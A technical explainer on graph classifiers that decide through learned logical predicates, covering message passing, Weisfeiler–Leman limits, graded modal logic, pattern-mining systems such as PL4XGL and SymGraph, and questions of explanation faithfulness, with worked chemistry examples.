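# Graph classifiers that decide by learned logical predicates: how they work, what they cost in accuracy, and whether their explanations are faithful

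## Graph classifiers, logical predicates and explanation by design

A graph classifier assigns a label to a whole graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. Many applications are in chemistry, where the nodes are atoms, the edges are bonds, and the label is a property of the molecule, such as whether it can pass from the blood into the brain. The usual classifier is a graph neural network, which turns the graph into lists of numbers and classifies those. These networks are often accurate, but a chemist who wants to know why one flagged a compound finds only trained weights. A smaller family of classifiers uses an explicit logical rule over small reusable patterns, such as "at least one nitro group and no carboxylic acid". In principle, the rule also explains the decision.

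Nitrobenzene is a convenient example. It has a ring of six carbon atoms, with a nitrogen atom bonded to one of them and two oxygen atoms bonded to the nitrogen. Without the hydrogens, which chemists usually leave out of the drawing, the molecule is a graph with nine nodes and nine edges, and each node is labeled with its element. The classifier has to decide whether the molecule is mutagenic, meaning that it causes changes in DNA.

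### Message passing and readout

Most graph neural networks are message-passing networks. Every node starts with a vector that encodes its own features, and in each layer the network recomputes that vector from the vectors of the node's neighbours. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, write the step for a node *v* as

$$x_v^{l+1} = \mathrm{UPD}\big(x_v^l,\ \mathrm{AGG}(\{\mathrm{MSG}(x_v^l, x_w^l) : w \text{ a neighbour of } v\})\big)$$

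MSG computes what each neighbour *w* contributes. AGG pools the contributions without regard to their order, usually by a sum, a mean or a maximum. UPD combines the pooled result with the node's old vector. These functions contain the trained weights, and the same functions apply at every node. Architectures such as GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and GIN differ mainly in how they define the three functions. After *L* layers, a node's vector depends only on the part of the graph within *L* steps of it (its *L*-hop neighbourhood).

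An example with one number per node illustrates this. Each oxygen in nitrobenzene starts with the value 1 and every other atom with 0. The layer adds up the neighbours' values, subtracts 1, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. The nitrogen has two oxygens and a carbon as neighbours, so its new value is 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 1. Each oxygen has only the nitrogen as a neighbour, so its new value is 0 − 1 = −1, which is clipped to 0. The carbons have no oxygen neighbours, so they also end at 0.

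To classify the whole molecule, the network combines all the node vectors in a step called the readout. Summing over nitrobenzene's nine atoms gives 1, so a classifier that labels a molecule "mutagenic" whenever the total reaches 1 would flag it. A molecule with two nitro groups would score 2. Taking the mean instead gives 1/9 for nitrobenzene but 1/30 for a thirty-atom molecule with one nitro group, so the mean depends on both the number of nitro groups and the size of the molecule.

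With the hand-picked weights in this example, the number means that the atom has at least two oxygen neighbours. Training does not guarantee that a number will have such a plain meaning. The message-passing baselines that Geng and colleagues trained hold 32 numbers per node, and nothing in the training pushes any of them to represent a property that has a name.

### What message passing cannot tell apart

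Some pairs of different graphs look the same to every message-passing network. The standard way to find them is the one-dimensional Weisfeiler–Leman test (1-WL, or colour refinement), which dates from 1968 and is much older than graph neural networks. It starts by colouring each node according to its features. In every round it then gives each node a new colour, fixed by the node's old colour together with the collection of its neighbours' colours, repeats included:

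$$c_v^{t+1} = \mathrm{hash}\big(c_v^t,\ \{\!\{c_w^t : w \text{ a neighbour of } v\}\!\}\big)$$

The rounds stop when no colour splits any further. If the two graphs then have different tallies of colours, they are certainly different graphs, but graphs with equal tallies may also differ.

The test cannot distinguish two separate triangles from one hexagon when all nodes are unlabelled. Both graphs have six nodes, each with two neighbours. All nodes start with the same colour, and so do their neighbours, so the first round gives them all the same new colour. The test then halts with six nodes of the same colour in each graph. The same happens with any two unlabelled graphs of equal size if every node in both has the same number of neighbours.

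Message passing is this procedure with vectors in place of colours. If 1-WL gives two graphs the same tally, a message-passing network must give them the same embedding, as *Empowering GNNs via Edge-Aware Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm* (2022) explains. GIN can distinguish every pair of graphs that 1-WL does, provided its aggregation, update and readout never map different inputs to the same output. Without node features, a message-passing network cannot detect triangles, and *A Short Tutorial on The Weisfeiler-Lehman Test And Its Variants* (2022) adds that it cannot count connected components either. It gives the two triangles and the hexagon the same embedding, although the first graph has two components and the second has one.

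The same failure occurs with real molecules. *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (Schwarzentruber, 2026) gives the example of decaprismane and dodecahedrane, two compounds of twenty carbons in which each carbon is bonded to three others. Decaprismane contains four-membered rings and dodecahedrane does not, yet 1-WL cannot distinguish their carbon skeletons. It also cannot distinguish those of a more everyday pair, decalin (two six-membered rings that share a bond) and bicyclopentyl (two five-membered rings with a bond between them). This limitation is a problem for anyone who wants a rule about rings of a particular size.

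How often this matters is less clear. Schwarzentruber also reports that the 1-WL test separates all non-isomorphic trees, and that its chance of failing on two random graphs goes to zero as the graphs grow. The different elements in a molecule also break many symmetries. A model that can distinguish graphs that 1-WL cannot will not necessarily classify real molecules better.

### Predicates, rules and graded modal logic

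A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about a node, an edge or a graph. "This atom is a nitrogen with at least two oxygen neighbours" is a predicate about a node, and the clipped sum above computed most of it. Counting the nodes that satisfy a node predicate and comparing the count with a threshold gives a predicate about the whole graph, such as "this molecule has at least one such nitrogen".

A rule in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of clauses, each of which is an AND of conditions. For example, an invented rule might classify a molecule as mutagenic if (nitro groups ≥ 1 AND carboxylic acids = 0) OR (three-membered rings containing oxygen ≥ 1). Geng and colleagues use this form, with conditions on predicate counts, for the final decision of their system SymGraph. The form is appealing because a positive answer needs only one true clause, which can serve as the explanation for that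 molecule. But even a simple condition can require a long rule. For example, "an odd number of these ten predicates hold" takes 512 clauses in DNF.

The node predicates themselves need a language, and the one that fits message passing is graded modal logic. Its formulas describe a node *x*, and there are only four ways to build one:

$$\varphi(x) ::= \mathrm{Col}(x)\ \mid\ \neg\varphi(x)\ \mid\ \varphi(x)\wedge\psi(x)\ \mid\ \exists^{\geq N} y\,\big(E(x,y)\wedge\varphi(y)\big)$$

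Here Col is a node label such as "nitrogen", *E*(*x*, *y*) means that *x* and *y* share an edge, and the last form means "at least *N* neighbours of *x* satisfy φ". The nitrogen in a nitro group is written N(*x*) ∧ ∃<sup>≥2</sup>*y* (*E*(*x*, *y*) ∧ O(*y*)). Formulas can nest, so they can also describe "a carbon next to such a nitrogen", which requires looking one edge further from *x*.

Because graded modal logic only looks from a node to its neighbours, no formula can express "there is a chlorine somewhere in this molecule", since the chlorine may be any distance away. Nor can a formula express "this atom lies in a triangle", because nodes with the same final 1-WL colour satisfy exactly the same formulas, and the nodes of the two triangles have the same colour as those of the hexagon. The logic also cannot express bond types. *LogiX-Me*, by Palumbo, Ragno and colleagues, gives the example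 of a carbon joined to at least three carbons by single bonds. Graded modal logic can express that the atom has at least three carbon neighbours, but not that the bonds are single.

### What the 2020 theorem establishes

The work on rule-based graph classifiers relies heavily on a theorem from *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020). The theorem applies to undirected graphs whose nodes each have one of finitely many colours, and to properties of single nodes that can be defined in first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "for all" and "there exists", ranging over nodes. A message-passing network captures such a property if it gives the right answer at every node of every graph. The theorem states that some message-passing network without a readout captures the property if and only if a formula of graded modal logic defines it.

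One half of the proof constructs a network with one vector component for each subformula, with value 1 where the subformula holds and 0 where it fails. An AND becomes the sum of two components minus 1, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. A NOT becomes 1 minus the component. "At least *N* neighbours satisfy φ" becomes the sum of the neighbours' components minus (*N* − 1), clipped again; with *N* = 2 this is the layer used on nitrobenzene. The number of layers equals the nesting depth of the formula's quantifiers. The other half of the proof shows that no choice of aggregation or update function lets a network express a first-order property that graded modal logic cannot express.

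A trained network may compute something that no first-order formula expresses, in which case the theorem supplies no formula for it. Schwarzentruber gives a one-layer network that accepts a node if it has more red neighbours than blue ones, a property that first-order logic cannot express. The theorem therefore does not prove that every message-passing network is equivalent to a logical rule. LogiX-GIN, a self-explainable network, has to constrain its layers so that they can be translated into graded modal logic.

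The theorem is also about classifying nodes, and Barceló and colleagues set graph classification aside in a footnote. They study networks that perform a readout over the whole graph inside each layer, and prove that these capture every property definable in C2. C2 is the fragment of first-order logic with only two variables plus counting quantifiers such as "at least five nodes". In theory, a single readout at the end is enough to capture the same properties.

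In their experiments, they tested the property "this node is red and the graph contains a blue node", which graded modal logic cannot express. A seven-layer network without readouts reached only 89% accuracy on its own training data of line-shaped graphs, while a single layer with a readout reached 100%. However, training does not always find a perfect network when one exists. For the most deeply nested C2 property they tried, a perfect network with readouts exists, but the best one they trained got only about 82% of the training nodes right.

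Barceló and colleagues left open whether readout networks can express any first-order property that C2 cannot. *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Can Express Logical Classifiers Beyond the Logic C2* (Hauke and Wałęga, 2026) shows that they can, using a property based on linear orderings. *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout* (Funk and Kojelis, 2026) shows that plain sums are enough to go beyond C2, but that the extra power disappears on graphs where the number of neighbours has a fixed upper limit, as it does in molecules. On such graphs, the first-order properties that readout networks capture are exactly those of graded modal logic extended with "at least *k* nodes anywhere in the graph satisfy φ". This is probably the most useful of the newer results for someone building a classifier, since a threshold on a predicate count has that form.

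Other refinements change the network instead of the graphs. Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga, in *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic*, cap every neighbour count at some fixed *k*. Each message-passing network without a readout then equals some formula of graded modal logic, and the first-order proviso is no longer needed. Wałęga and Cuenca Grau (2026), in *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, prove a similar correspondence without fixing an architecture. They match the existential fragment of the logic with networks whose positive answers stay positive whenever the graph becomes part of a larger one. *Unifying approach to uniform expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) covers networks that aggregate over chosen subgraph templates, again with capped counts, and matches them with a logic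 that has one counting operator per template.

### Explaining afterwards or by design

A post-hoc explanation comes from applying a separate method to a trained model, typically to mark the atoms that mattered most or to fit a rule to the model's answers. A self-explainable model produces its explanation as it makes the prediction. A rule fitted afterwards sometimes agrees with the network, but nothing guarantees that it will, so Geng and colleagues overstate the problem when they say post-hoc methods "inherently lack faithfulness". Palumbo and colleagues make the milder claim that such explanations often fail to capture the model's true reasoning.

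Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model used. Plausibility is the degree to which it agrees with what people believe or with a known answer. If the mutagenic molecules in a training set happen to be the larger ones, a network may learn to classify by size. An explanation that highlights the nitro group would then seem right to a chemist but misdescribe the network. The correct explanation, "It has more than thirty atoms", would seem absurd to the same chemist. Someone looking for errors in the model needs the explanation based on size, but a test that rewards agreement with chemists would score the nitro group explanation higher. Numerical scores for faithfulness are called fidelity, and their definitions vary from paper to paper.

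When a classifier's model is a logical rule, that rule is a faithful explanation by construction, provided the reader sees the exact rule the program runs. Designers often shorten the rule or translate it into pictures of substructures, and these versions are not automatically faithful.

"Self-explainable" also covers models that involve no rules at all, and several of these serve as standard comparisons:

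- GIB uses an information bottleneck to pick out a subgraph that keeps what is relevant to the label and discards the rest.
- ProtGNN compares the embedding of the input graph with a set of learned prototypes.
- PIGNN, an earlier design by one of the developers of LogiX-GIN, also decides by similarity to prototypes.
- KerGNN uses graph kernels, which are measures of similarity between graphs, and explains a prediction by the substructures that the input resembles.
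- GNAN adds up separately learned functions of single features, which a reader can plot one at a time.

A reader can see from a prototype which example the model matched, but the similarity score still comes from an opaque embedding, so prototype models are only partly explainable by design.

### The benchmark datasets

The same few datasets recur throughout this literature. The sizes below are those that Geng and colleagues list.

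| Dataset | Graphs | Average nodes | What the label records |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Mutagenicity | 4,337 | 30.3 | whether a compound causes mutations in a bacterium |
| MUTAG | 188 | 17.9 | whether a nitroaromatic compound is mutagenic |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | 29.9 | whether a compound is active against cancer cells |
| BBBP | 2,050 | 23.9 | whether a compound crosses the blood–brain barrier |
| BACE | 1,513 | 34.1 | whether a compound inhibits the enzyme β-secretase 1 |
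| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 39.1 | whether a protein is an enzyme |
| BA-2Motifs | 1,000 | 25.0 | which of two planted motifs the graph contains |
| BAMultiShapes | 1,000 | 40.0 | whether the graph contains certain combinations of planted motifs |

BA-2Motifs and BAMultiShapes are artificial datasets built by adding small shapes to Barabási–Albert graphs, which are random graphs that grow by attaching new nodes preferentially to well-connected ones. In BAMultiShapes, the shapes are houses, grids and wheels. Class 0 contains plain graphs and graphs with a single shape, and class 1 contains graphs with combinations of these shapes. Because the rule behind the labels is known, explanations can be checked against it. For the molecular and protein datasets, explanations can only be checked against what chemists and biologists have found so far.

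Results on MUTAG need particular care. All its compounds are nitroaromatics, so "contains a nitro group" cannot separate the two classes, even though it sounds like a sensible explanation of mutagenicity. The dataset is also so small that a test set of one fifth has only 38 molecules, and changing a single prediction moves the accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

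## Finding subgraph patterns to use as predicates

The most direct way to get predicates is to search the training graphs for patterns that are common in one class and rare in the other. Long before graph neural networks became popular, *Theories for mutagenicity* (Srinivasan, Muggleton and colleagues, 1996) did this with inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover the positive examples and exclude the negative ones. The program, Progol, took as input 230 nitroaromatic compounds, each described by one fact per atom and one per bond, plus two measurements of the whole molecule. Chemists had already fitted a linear regression with four hand-picked features to 188 of these compounds. Those 188 are now the MUTAG dataset, so MUTAG is a selection of molecules that a very simple model could handle. Regression reached 89% on them. Progol reached 82% from atoms and bonds,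 and 88% once it also had definitions of rings, nitro groups and similar building blocks. On the other 42 compounds, regression fell to 67%, while Progol and a decision tree on the chemists' features both reached 83%. A related paper, *Mutagenesis*, reports that Progol confirmed some known chemistry from atoms and bonds alone and proposed a new structural alert, a substructure that warns of toxicity.

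Frequent-subgraph mining came from database research a few years later. Jeon, Park and Oh (2024), in *PL4XGL*, trace it to Inokuchi, Washio and Motoda (2000), who grew patterns from simple to complex, and to Yan and Han (2002), who enumerated them depth first. These methods depend on pruning. A pattern cannot occur in more graphs than any of its parts, so once a pattern is too rare, the search can skip every larger pattern that contains it. But a frequent pattern doesn't necessarily help with classification, as the nitro group in MUTAG shows.

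### A language for patterns

PL4XGL replaces fixed subgraphs with short programs in a graph description language, GDL. A program lists node variables and edges between them, and gives each one an interval for every feature. In MUTAG the only node feature is a code for the element, with 0 for carbon, 1 for nitrogen and 2 for oxygen, so a program for the nitro group could read:

```
node x <[1, 1]>
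node y <[2, 2]>
node z <[2, 2]>
edge (x, y)
edge (x, z)
target graph
```

An omitted bound counts as infinite, so the two edges here accept any type of bond. The last line makes this a predicate about the whole graph; a program can also target a node or an edge. A graph *G* matches a program *P* if there is an assignment η that sends each variable to a different node of *G*, such that every node's features lie in their intervals and every listed edge exists with features in its intervals:

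$$G \models P \iff \exists \eta.\ (G,\eta) \in [\![P]\!]$$

Different variables must map to different nodes, so the program above matches only if there are two separate oxygens. A program with three variables and three edges in a cycle matches a triangle but not a hexagon, so GDL can separate the pair of graphs that the 1-WL test cannot tell apart. GDL can also require single bonds, which graded modal logic cannot.

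However, GDL cannot express negation, so no program can specify "contains no carboxylic acid". Extra edges never prevent a match, so a program for a chain of six carbons also matches a six-membered carbon ring. GDL cannot express comparisons either, such as Jeon and colleagues' example, "more oxygens than chlorines".

The intervals suit quantities such as a node's number of neighbours better than they suit element codes. The interval [2, ∞] means "at least two" for the number of neighbours, but for MUTAG's element codes it means "anything except carbon and nitrogen", which is a category only because of the order in which the elements were numbered.

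### The mining loop

For graph classification, PL4XGL runs one search per training graph, and GDLNN, a later system from Jeon and Park (2025), in *GDLNN*, reuses the procedure. Each search goes from the specific to the general:

1. Turn the whole training graph into a program, with a variable for every node, all the edges, and intervals that contain only the exact feature values.
2. List every program that is one edit away. An edit deletes a node with its edges, deletes an edge, or widens an interval by moving one end to infinity.
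3. Score these programs on the training set and move to a better one. If the score is equal, prefer the more general program.
4. Stop when every edit would lower the score.

The score of a program *P* for class *y* is close to its precision:

$$\mathrm{Score}(P,y)=\frac{\text{number of training graphs of class } y \text{ that match } P}{\text{number of all training graphs that match } P\ +\ \varepsilon}$$

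Jeon and Park illustrate this with four directed graphs, each with four nodes. Each node has one number between 1 and 4. G1 and G3 belong to class 1, G2 and G4 to class 2. Suppose ε = 1 and the search starts from G3. The program for the whole of G3 matches only G3, so it scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Deleting one node leaves the path 3 → 2 → 1, which still matches only G3 and scores 1/2. The search accepts the edit because the new program is more general.

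G1 contains the path 4 → 2 → 1. If the search widens the first interval from [3, 3] to [3, ∞], the program matches both G1 and G3, and the score rises to 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3. If another edit made the program also match one of the class 2 graphs, the score would fall to 2/(3 + 1) = 1/2, so the search would reject it.

With this pattern and a second one that matches only G2 and G4, the four graphs become the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). GDLNN feeds such vectors to a small neural network. PL4XGL classifies a graph without a neural network. It finds the highest-scoring program that matches the graph, predicts that program's class, and returns the program as the explanation.

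The search is greedy, so it can miss a good pattern that takes two edits to reach if the first edit alone lowers the score. Jeon and colleagues tested this on two artificial node-classification tasks, using the version of the search that starts from the most general program and adds conditions. On Tree-Cycles, accuracy was 70.4% when the search considered one edit at a time and 100% when it considered up to two. With up to eight, accuracy fell to 98.8%, which they attribute to overfitting, and training time rose from one second to about 25 minutes. On the real datasets, they considered only one edit at a time because considering two exceeded their two-day limit.

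### How epsilon decides what counts as a good pattern

Without ε, the score would be plain precision, and any pattern that matched only one graph would get a perfect score if that graph were in the right class. ε penalises patterns with few matches, but small values hardly do so. The table compares a pattern that matches a single graph, in the right class, with one that matches 50 graphs in the right class and 5 outside it.

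| ε | 1 correct, 0 wrong | 50 correct, 5 wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.909 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.907 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.893 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.769 |

The two patterns have equal scores at ε = 5/49, or about 0.102. Below that value the memorised pattern scores higher, so PL4XGL uses it to label any new graph that matches both.

A small ε can also keep the search from finding broader patterns. A training graph that no other graph contains starts with a score of 1/(1 + ε), which is 0.909 at ε = 0.1. The score never falls during a search, so a search from that graph cannot reach the broader pattern, which scores 0.907. At ε = 1 the search starts from 0.5, which leaves plenty of room for the score to rise.

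Both systems choose ε by accuracy on a validation set. PL4XGL tries 0.1, 1 and 10. For GDLNN, the main text lists 0.1, 1 and 1% of the training set size, but the appendix has 0.01 in place of 1, so anyone reproducing the results should check the values in the code. Validation is a weak safeguard on a dataset as small as MUTAG. A builder can also require each pattern to match a minimum number of graphs.

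### Choosing which patterns to keep

One search per training graph yields thousands of patterns, many of them nearly identical. PL4XGL keeps them all, although it used only 5% of them for classification on MUTAG. GDLNN keeps the *k* highest-scoring patterns, where *k* ranges from 1% to 100% of the number of training graphs.

Keeping only the highest-scoring patterns can leave most graphs with no match. *ProgNet* (Jeon, Park and Jang, 2026), a successor to GDLNN, ranked the patterns for Mutagenicity by precision, and the top ones matched only 38% of the test graphs. On MUTAG, all the top patterns matched the same test molecules. This ranking left out ε, so GDLNN's own rule with a large ε might do better.

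ProgNet instead adds patterns one at a time, each time taking the one with the highest ratio of newly covered graphs of the right class to all the graphs it matches. Suppose pattern A matches 40 correct graphs, B matches 39 of the same 40, and C matches 30 other correct graphs and 5 wrong ones. Ranking by precision would put A and B first. ProgNet takes A, after which B scores 0/39 and C scores 30/35, so it takes C next. With this rule, coverage on Mutagenicity rose to 99%. On most datasets, a fifth of the candidates or fewer covered as many test graphs as the full set. But ProgNet selects patterns before the classifier is trained, so it may discard a pattern that the classifier could have used.

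ProgNet kept 23 patterns for MUTAG, and removing the most important one lowers test accuracy from 100% to 55%. That pattern has nine node variables. One must be a carbon, the other eight can be any element, and some of the edges must be aromatic bonds. PL4XGL found what looks like the same pattern, and its version matched 77% of the mutagenic molecules and none of the others. The pattern names only one element because the search prefers general programs and drops every element requirement it can without lowering the score. A program can check the pattern exactly, but it doesn't correspond to any structure that chemists have a name for.

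### Existence or counting

In GDLNN, as in PL4XGL, a pattern outputs 1 if the graph contains at least one match and 0 otherwise, so a nitro pattern gives the same output for a molecule with one nitro group as for a molecule with three. A longer program with two copies of the pattern, using six node variables, would express "at least two nitro groups", but the search would have to find that program separately.

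Jeon and Park describe counting matches as a richer alternative to testing whether one exists, but say they chose the existence test because it is faster. A program that tests existence can stop at the first match instead of finding them all. Their formula for the number of matches counts assignments of variables to nodes, so it can count the same group or ring more than once. The nitro program has two assignments in nitrobenzene, because *y* and *z* can swap oxygens, and a program for a ring of six carbons has twelve on a single benzene ring. Dividing by the number of symmetries of the pattern gives the number of groups or rings.

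Graph kernels have long used pattern counts, and many compare graphs by the substructures they share. *Explainable Graph Representation Learning via Graph Pattern Analysis* (2025) starts from these counts to explain what a graph's vector captures. SymGraph's rules also use counts, with a threshold on each.

### What mining costs

An average Mutagenicity molecule has about 30 atoms and 31 bonds. That allows 61 deletions and 122 widenings, or about 180 candidate programs in the first step alone. Without shortcuts, checking each candidate against some 3,500 training graphs takes more than 600,000 matching tests. The method runs a separate search for every training graph, but the searches are independent, so they can run in parallel.

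The ProgNet experiments ran on a 64-core processor and include times, in minutes, for GSAT, a neural network that learns which edges matter as it trains.

| Dataset | Mining the patterns | Training GSAT |
|---|---:|---:|
| MUTAG | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| BBBP | 8.9 | 2.8 |
| NCI1 | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| BACE | 14.3 | 2.2 |
| PROTEINS | 74.1 | 1.9 |
| BA-2Motifs | 210.7 | 1.9 |
| Mutagenicity | 273.1 | 6.2 |

The number of graphs is a poor predictor of mining time. NCI1 and Mutagenicity have similar numbers of molecules of similar size, yet mining took twenty times as long on Mutagenicity. On HIV, the largest dataset anyone tried with PL4XGL (41,127 molecules), mining did not finish within two days, while an ordinary graph neural network trained in 12 minutes.

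The PL4XGL and GDLNN papers argue that mining is worth the time it takes because explaining predictions afterwards takes almost none. Whether it saves time overall depends on the method it is compared with. Both papers compare against SubgraphX, a post-hoc method that searches for an important subgraph separately for every prediction. On Mutagenicity, Jeon and colleagues measured 605 minutes for training a network and explaining its test predictions with SubgraphX, and 300 minutes for PL4XGL. GSAT took 7 minutes for both training and explanation.

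### Learned clusters instead of mined patterns

A network can also learn its own patterns during training, without a search. *Subgraph Concept Networks* (Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues, 2026) introduces a network that first computes node vectors by message passing. It then gives each node a degree of membership in each of *K* clusters, and the nodes that belong strongly to one cluster form a "subgraph". The network processes the graph again once per cluster, weighted by membership, and averages the result into one vector per cluster. A small network turns each vector into an importance score between 0 and 1, and the final prediction uses the *K* scores. Extra loss terms push the nodes of a cluster to be connected, and push similar nodes in different graphs into the same cluster.

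This avoids the computation that mining requires, and the classification loss shapes the clusters directly. On Mutagenicity the network reached 80.5%, slightly above the concept-based networks in the same comparison. But no written condition defines membership in a cluster. To explain a cluster, the developers draw the graphs nearest to its centre and colour the nodes by membership, and the reader has to guess what the graphs have in common. A GDL program can be awkward to read, but anyone can check whether a given molecule matches it.

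The number of clusters is also fixed in advance, so patterns that the classifier needs to tell apart can end up in the same cluster. In the artificial Grid-House dataset, a graph is positive if it contains a grid or a house but not both. In the example shown by Magister and colleagues, the network put the grid and the house into one cluster, with an importance score of 0.76. The clusters that covered the irrelevant background scored between 0.55 and 0.74, and the design does not guarantee that a higher score means greater importance.

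Magister and colleagues also tested how well the concepts predict the label by training decision trees on them. On Mutagenicity, a tree trained only on the subgraph concepts reached 56.6% accuracy, and adding the importance scores raised it to 76.7%. Most of the information about the label was therefore in the scores, which come from a neural network, rather than in the concepts, which a reader can inspect.

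## Building predicates from the shape and contents of a neighbourhood

SymGraph, developed by Geng and colleagues, sorts the neighbourhoods of all nodes by shape and then by content, and treats each resulting type as a predicate. It does not search for patterns. Every node in the training set satisfies exactly one predicate, so a molecule is represented by how many atoms of each type it contains. The 1-WL test also counts node types, but SymGraph's types come with written conditions.

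### From an atom to a predicate

The procedure for a single node has five steps:

1. Cut out the node's *L*-hop neighbourhood, including every edge between the nodes in it. Geng and colleagues set *L* to 1 for PROTEINS and the two artificial datasets, and to 2 for Mutagenicity, NCI1 and BBBP.
2. Hash the shape. This step ignores elements and all other features. It runs colour refinement on the neighbourhood and turns the final tally of colours into a short string. Neighbourhoods with the same shape always get the same string.
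3. Group the nodes and the edges into orbits. An orbit is a set of nodes that the symmetries of the neighbourhood can exchange, such as the three tips of a three-armed star. The star's three edges also form an orbit.
4. Summarise the features in each orbit, with a histogram for categories such as elements and a mean for continuous values. The summaries, joined in a fixed order, form one vector.
5. Send the vector down a decision tree. Each shape has its own tree, and the leaf that the vector reaches is the content type.

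The predicate is the pair of the shape hash *h* and the leaf *q*. A node *v* satisfies it if both parts match:

$$\mathrm{Eval}(v, (h,q)) = \mathbb{I}\big(\mathrm{Hash}(S_v)=h\big)\cdot \mathbb{I}\big(f(Z_v)=q\big)$$

Here *S<sub>v</sub>* is the neighbourhood, *Z<sub>v</sub>* is the vector from step 4, and *f* is the tree for that shape. Each path to a leaf is an AND of thresholds, so a reader can write down the condition on the contents. The trees learn from weak labels, because only whole molecules are labelled and each atom inherits its molecule's label.

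The definition of an orbit refers to exact symmetries, but the published algorithm groups nodes that have the same colour after colour refinement, so a reimplementation that follows the definition can produce different groups. The two groupings are the same when the neighbourhood is a tree. They differ, for example, when a node is joined to every corner of a triangle and of a separate square. Colour refinement puts all seven corners in one group, although no symmetry maps a triangle corner to a square corner.

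The algorithm also drops some node orbits to save space. According to the paper's text, it drops nodes that belong to "symmetric" edge orbits, but in the pseudocode it drops every node that touches an edge. The pseudocode would leave no node orbits in a connected neighbourhood of two or more nodes, yet Geng and colleagues' example rule contains a node orbit.

The graph-classification version does not record which node is the centre. Suppose the only features are elements and the graph has no hydrogens. The two-hop neighbourhood of the oxygen in 1-propanol is then the path O–C–C, and that of a methyl carbon in diethyl ether is C–C–O, which is the same path. The two atoms therefore satisfy the same predicate. Richer features, such as the number of attached hydrogens, can separate them. SymGraph's node-classification version adds a flag for the orbit that contains the centre, but that flag would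 not help here, because the two ends of the path form one orbit and the centre belongs to it in both cases. A builder would have to mark the centre before computing the orbits, so that the centre gets its own orbit.

### Nitrobenzene, from atoms to a decision

At one hop, nitrobenzene's nine atoms have neighbourhoods of three shapes:

| Atoms | Shape | Contents | Predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| nitrogen | star with three arms | hub N; tips C, O, O | *p*₁ |
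| carbon bonded to the nitrogen | star with three arms | hub C; tips C, C, N | *p*₂ |
| the other five carbons | path of three nodes | middle C; ends C, C | *p*₃ |
| two oxygens | single edge | ends N, O | *p*₄ |

In this invented example, the tree for the star has two leaves, which it separates by the condition "at least two oxygens among the tips". The other two shapes have one leaf each, so their contents make no difference. Counting the atoms that satisfy each predicate gives the predicate count vector:

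$$\mathbf{v}_G[j]=\sum_{v\in V_G}\mathrm{Eval}(v,p_j),\qquad \mathbf{v}_{\text{nitrobenzene}}=(1,1,5,2)$$

The entries add up to nine because each atom counts once.

Benzoic acid has the same skeleton, with a carbon in place of the nitrogen. That carbon also has one carbon and two oxygens as neighbours, so it satisfies *p*₁. Benzoic acid therefore gets the same vector, (1, 1, 5, 2), and no final classifier can separate the two molecules. Adding a third leaf for the star separates them by splitting *p*₁ into *p*₁ₐ, where the hub is nitrogen, and *p*₁ᵦ, where it is not. The vectors become (1, 0, 1, 5, 2) for nitrobenzene and (0, 1, 1, 5, 2) for benzoic acid.

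The final decision is a rule over these counts, which Geng and colleagues call a quantitative DNF:

$$\bigvee_{m}\ \bigwedge_{(j,\,\mathrm{op},\,\kappa)\in R_m}\big(C_j(G)\ \mathrm{op}\ \kappa\big)\ \Rightarrow\ y$$

*C<sub>j</sub>*(*G*) is the count of predicate *j*, κ is a whole number, and op is ≥, < or =. A second decision tree learns the rule, and each path that ends in class *y* gives one clause. Replacing this tree with a random forest raises accuracy, but the classifier no longer has a single rule. With the clause "*p*₁ₐ ≥ 1 AND *p*₁ᵦ = 0", the classifier labels nitrobenzene mutagenic and benzoic acid non-mutagenic. The clause roughly means "a nitro group and no carboxylic acid", but *p*₁ᵦ also holds for the corresponding carbon in an ester, so "carboxylic acid" is narrower than the predicate.

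### Choosing the number of leaves

SymGraph chooses a number of leaves λ<sub>*k*</sub>, from 1 to 16, for each shape *k*. With one leaf, only the shape matters. Too few leaves merge molecules that the classifier needs to separate, while too many split the training atoms into groups that rarely recur.

SymGraph grows one tree per shape to the maximum size and records which leaf each training node reaches at every smaller size, because regrowing every tree for each combination would be slow. Testing a new combination then takes only table lookups and one final tree to measure accuracy.

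A genetic algorithm searches the combinations. Each candidate is a list of leaf numbers, with the score

$$\mathrm{Fitness}(\lambda)=\text{validation accuracy}-\gamma\sum_k \lambda_k$$

The second term penalises large vocabularies. The search starts with 100 random lists and runs for five generations. Each generation keeps the two best lists and produces the other 98 from lists that scored well, by mixing two parents or copying one and then changing some entries by one. Even 50 shapes would give about 10<sup>60</sup> possible lists, and the search scores only about 590 of them. The resulting vocabulary is therefore a good choice among those scored, although it is described as "optimal" in the algorithm.

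The experiments split each dataset 8:2 into training and test graphs, with no separate validation set, and the search takes the training labels as input. The validation accuracy must therefore be measured on graphs from the training set. A builder should hold out some of those graphs before growing the trees, because a tree with more leaves will nearly always score higher on the graphs it was grown on.

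### Reading a published rule

Geng and colleagues give this example of a predicate's condition, from BBBP:

(Orbit 0: #O = 1) ∧ (Orbit 1: #(C-C) ≥ 2)

Orbit 0 contains a single node at the centre of the drawing. A node holds only one atom, so "#O = 1" means that this atom is an oxygen, not that the molecule contains exactly one oxygen. Orbit 1 contains four edges, at least two of which must join two carbons. An edge that ends at the oxygen cannot join two carbons, so these four edges must lie further out. The simplest shape that fits is an oxygen with two neighbours, each with two more neighbours.

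The printed condition leaves out the shape, which the predicate also requires. The central oxygens of diisopropyl ether and acetic anhydride both have the shape just described, and both satisfy the predicate. All four outer edges are C–C in diisopropyl ether, while two are C–C and two are C=O in acetic anhydride. A reader who saw only the printed condition would expect diethyl ether to pass too, because its oxygen also has two C–C bonds nearby. It fails because the oxygen's two-hop neighbourhood is a path of five atoms, which has a different hash.

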